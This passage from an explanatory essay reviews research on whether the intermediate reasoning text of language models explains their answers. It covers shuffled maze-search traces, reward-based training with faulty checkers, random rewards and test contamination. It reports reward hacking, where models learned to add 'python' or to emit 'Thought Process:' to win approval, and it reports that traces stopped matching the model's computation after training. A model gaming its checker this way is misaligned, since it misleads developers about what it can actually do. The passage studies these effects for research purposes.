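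A trace passes this check only if it reaches the goal and yields the path that the model gives as its answer, so a valid trace guarantees a correct path. But a model can also give a correct path after an invalid trace. On mazes without loops, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with valid traces. For another model, trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. One illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, so some of the invalid traces may have been nearly right.

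The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze in the training data had its own correct path but the record of a search through a different maze. The models trained on these data never wrote a valid trace when they solved a maze. But on mazes without loops they found a correct path 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on the right traces. A model trained only on paths did so 10.0% of the time. On the mazes with random walls, the model trained on shuffled traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on the right ones.

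Shuffling didn't always help. On one unfamiliar type of maze, the model with shuffled traces solved 52.6% and the model with unshuffled traces solved 54.0%. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the traces reduced accuracy, which recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters, rather than their correctness.

Here we want to explain the models' success, as we did when we asked why Renzo got to the shop on time, and the written steps count as correct if they follow the rules of A*. This kind of correctness doesn't explain the success, because the models with shuffled traces had none of it and did at least as well on most of the tests. But that doesn't show that they solved the mazes by incorrect reasoning. They had to take account of the walls somehow to solve thousands of new mazes, and they may have used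 a sound method that the traces don't record. The paths in their training data were also always correct, so nobody has shown that a model could learn to solve mazes from wrong answers.

The researchers trained the models further, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the traces. For the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with valid traces therefore fell from about 46 in every 100 mazes to 39, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50, so all of the improvement came from solutions whose written steps were wrong. The model trained on mazes without loops improved while its traces stayed almost entirely valid, so rewarding answers doesn't always have this effect.

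*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same research group, calls treating such text as reasoning wishful and says there is little concrete evidence for it. The maze experiments show only that the text needn't have the meaning a reader would give it, and Valmeekam and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim it never can. In the example of the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the computation. Training on mazes is also very different from how commercial models learn, although the researchers report broadly similar results from fine-tuning a larger model already trained on ordinary text.

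### Rewarding right answers

Developers now train many models by rewarding answers that a program has checked. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a question, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the others. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the answers with positive scores more probable. If the program accepts two answers out of eight, those two score about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

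Correctness, in the sense of truth, seems to explain the model's dispositions here, since the model comes to reason in certain ways because those ways led to true answers. But training responds to the checker's verdict, just as a pupil's habits may depend on what his teacher believes about carrying. Once the verdict and the text of an answer are fixed, the answer's truth makes no further difference to training. Its truth can still be a cause, as the lesson at Hill School was. To find out how much truth contributes, we need cases where the checker's verdict is wrong.

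Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such cases. Checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The survey measures the remaining connection between truth and reward by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

If the checker errs at random on 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, it accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2. A right answer still gets more reward on average, so the model would probably still learn, but more slowly. If the checker errs half the time on both, J is 0 and the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right.

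This agrees fairly well with an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, almost as high as the 75.85% it reached with accurate rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, it learned nothing. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which the value of J doesn't predict.

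Errors that a model can exploit do much more damage. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. In a third experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to approve any answer with a promising opening, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In both cases, the model developed its new habits because certain answers were approved, whether or not they were correct. A sound checker approves answers because they are correct, so their correctness helps explain the habits the model develops.

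Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, report results that seem to contradict the findings above. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of Lv's model that specializes in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, by 21.4 points when they rewarded answers at random, and by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer. In most of their experiments with Llama and with OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the random and wrong-answer rewards had no effect or made the models worse.

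Their first explanation was that training had brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short Python program as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the program. It did so in about 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. But writing code more often can't explain the whole improvement. The figures imply a score of about 49.4% before training. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. So either the model also got better at answering with code, or something else changed.

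It also wasn't clear how random rewards could strengthen one habit rather than another. A revised version of the paper from February 2026 attributes the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far a single round of training may change the probability of each choice. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A choice with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping doesn't restrain its rise. Random pushes in both directions will then tend to favour whatever the model already does most. In this version, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains without any real improvement in what a model can do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also gives clipping a central role, but says that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied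 the model's choices are.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems released after Qwen, Qwen's rate was zero. They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have memorized. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

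Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. On a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than true answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding true answers clearly worked better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that researchers have found Qwen's contamination only in the test problems, not in the training problems, but memorized test answers are what would inflate a test score. A better objection to Wu and colleagues is that long arithmetic may not let the model use the habits that help it with other problems, so their experiment doesn't show that memory is all that random rewards can bring out.

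Two other results suggest that it isn't. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model too, though only on two of the types of task tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random pieces of text. The outcome depended sharply on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. There was no real problem with an answer to remember, so the model's response to training must have depended on what the instruction led it to write. The paper also found that two versions of the model changed by different amounts when trained on identical texts and rewards.

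These experiments examine why a model has its dispositions, and the kind of correctness they vary is the truth of the rewarded answers. They show that a disposition can become stronger even when truth plays no part during that stage of training. Truth may still have contributed earlier, because Qwen2.5-Math learned to write code, and perhaps memorized answers, from text in which people had mostly written solutions that worked. If that text had been full of programs that gave wrong results, the same random rewards would presumably have made the model worse at mathematics.
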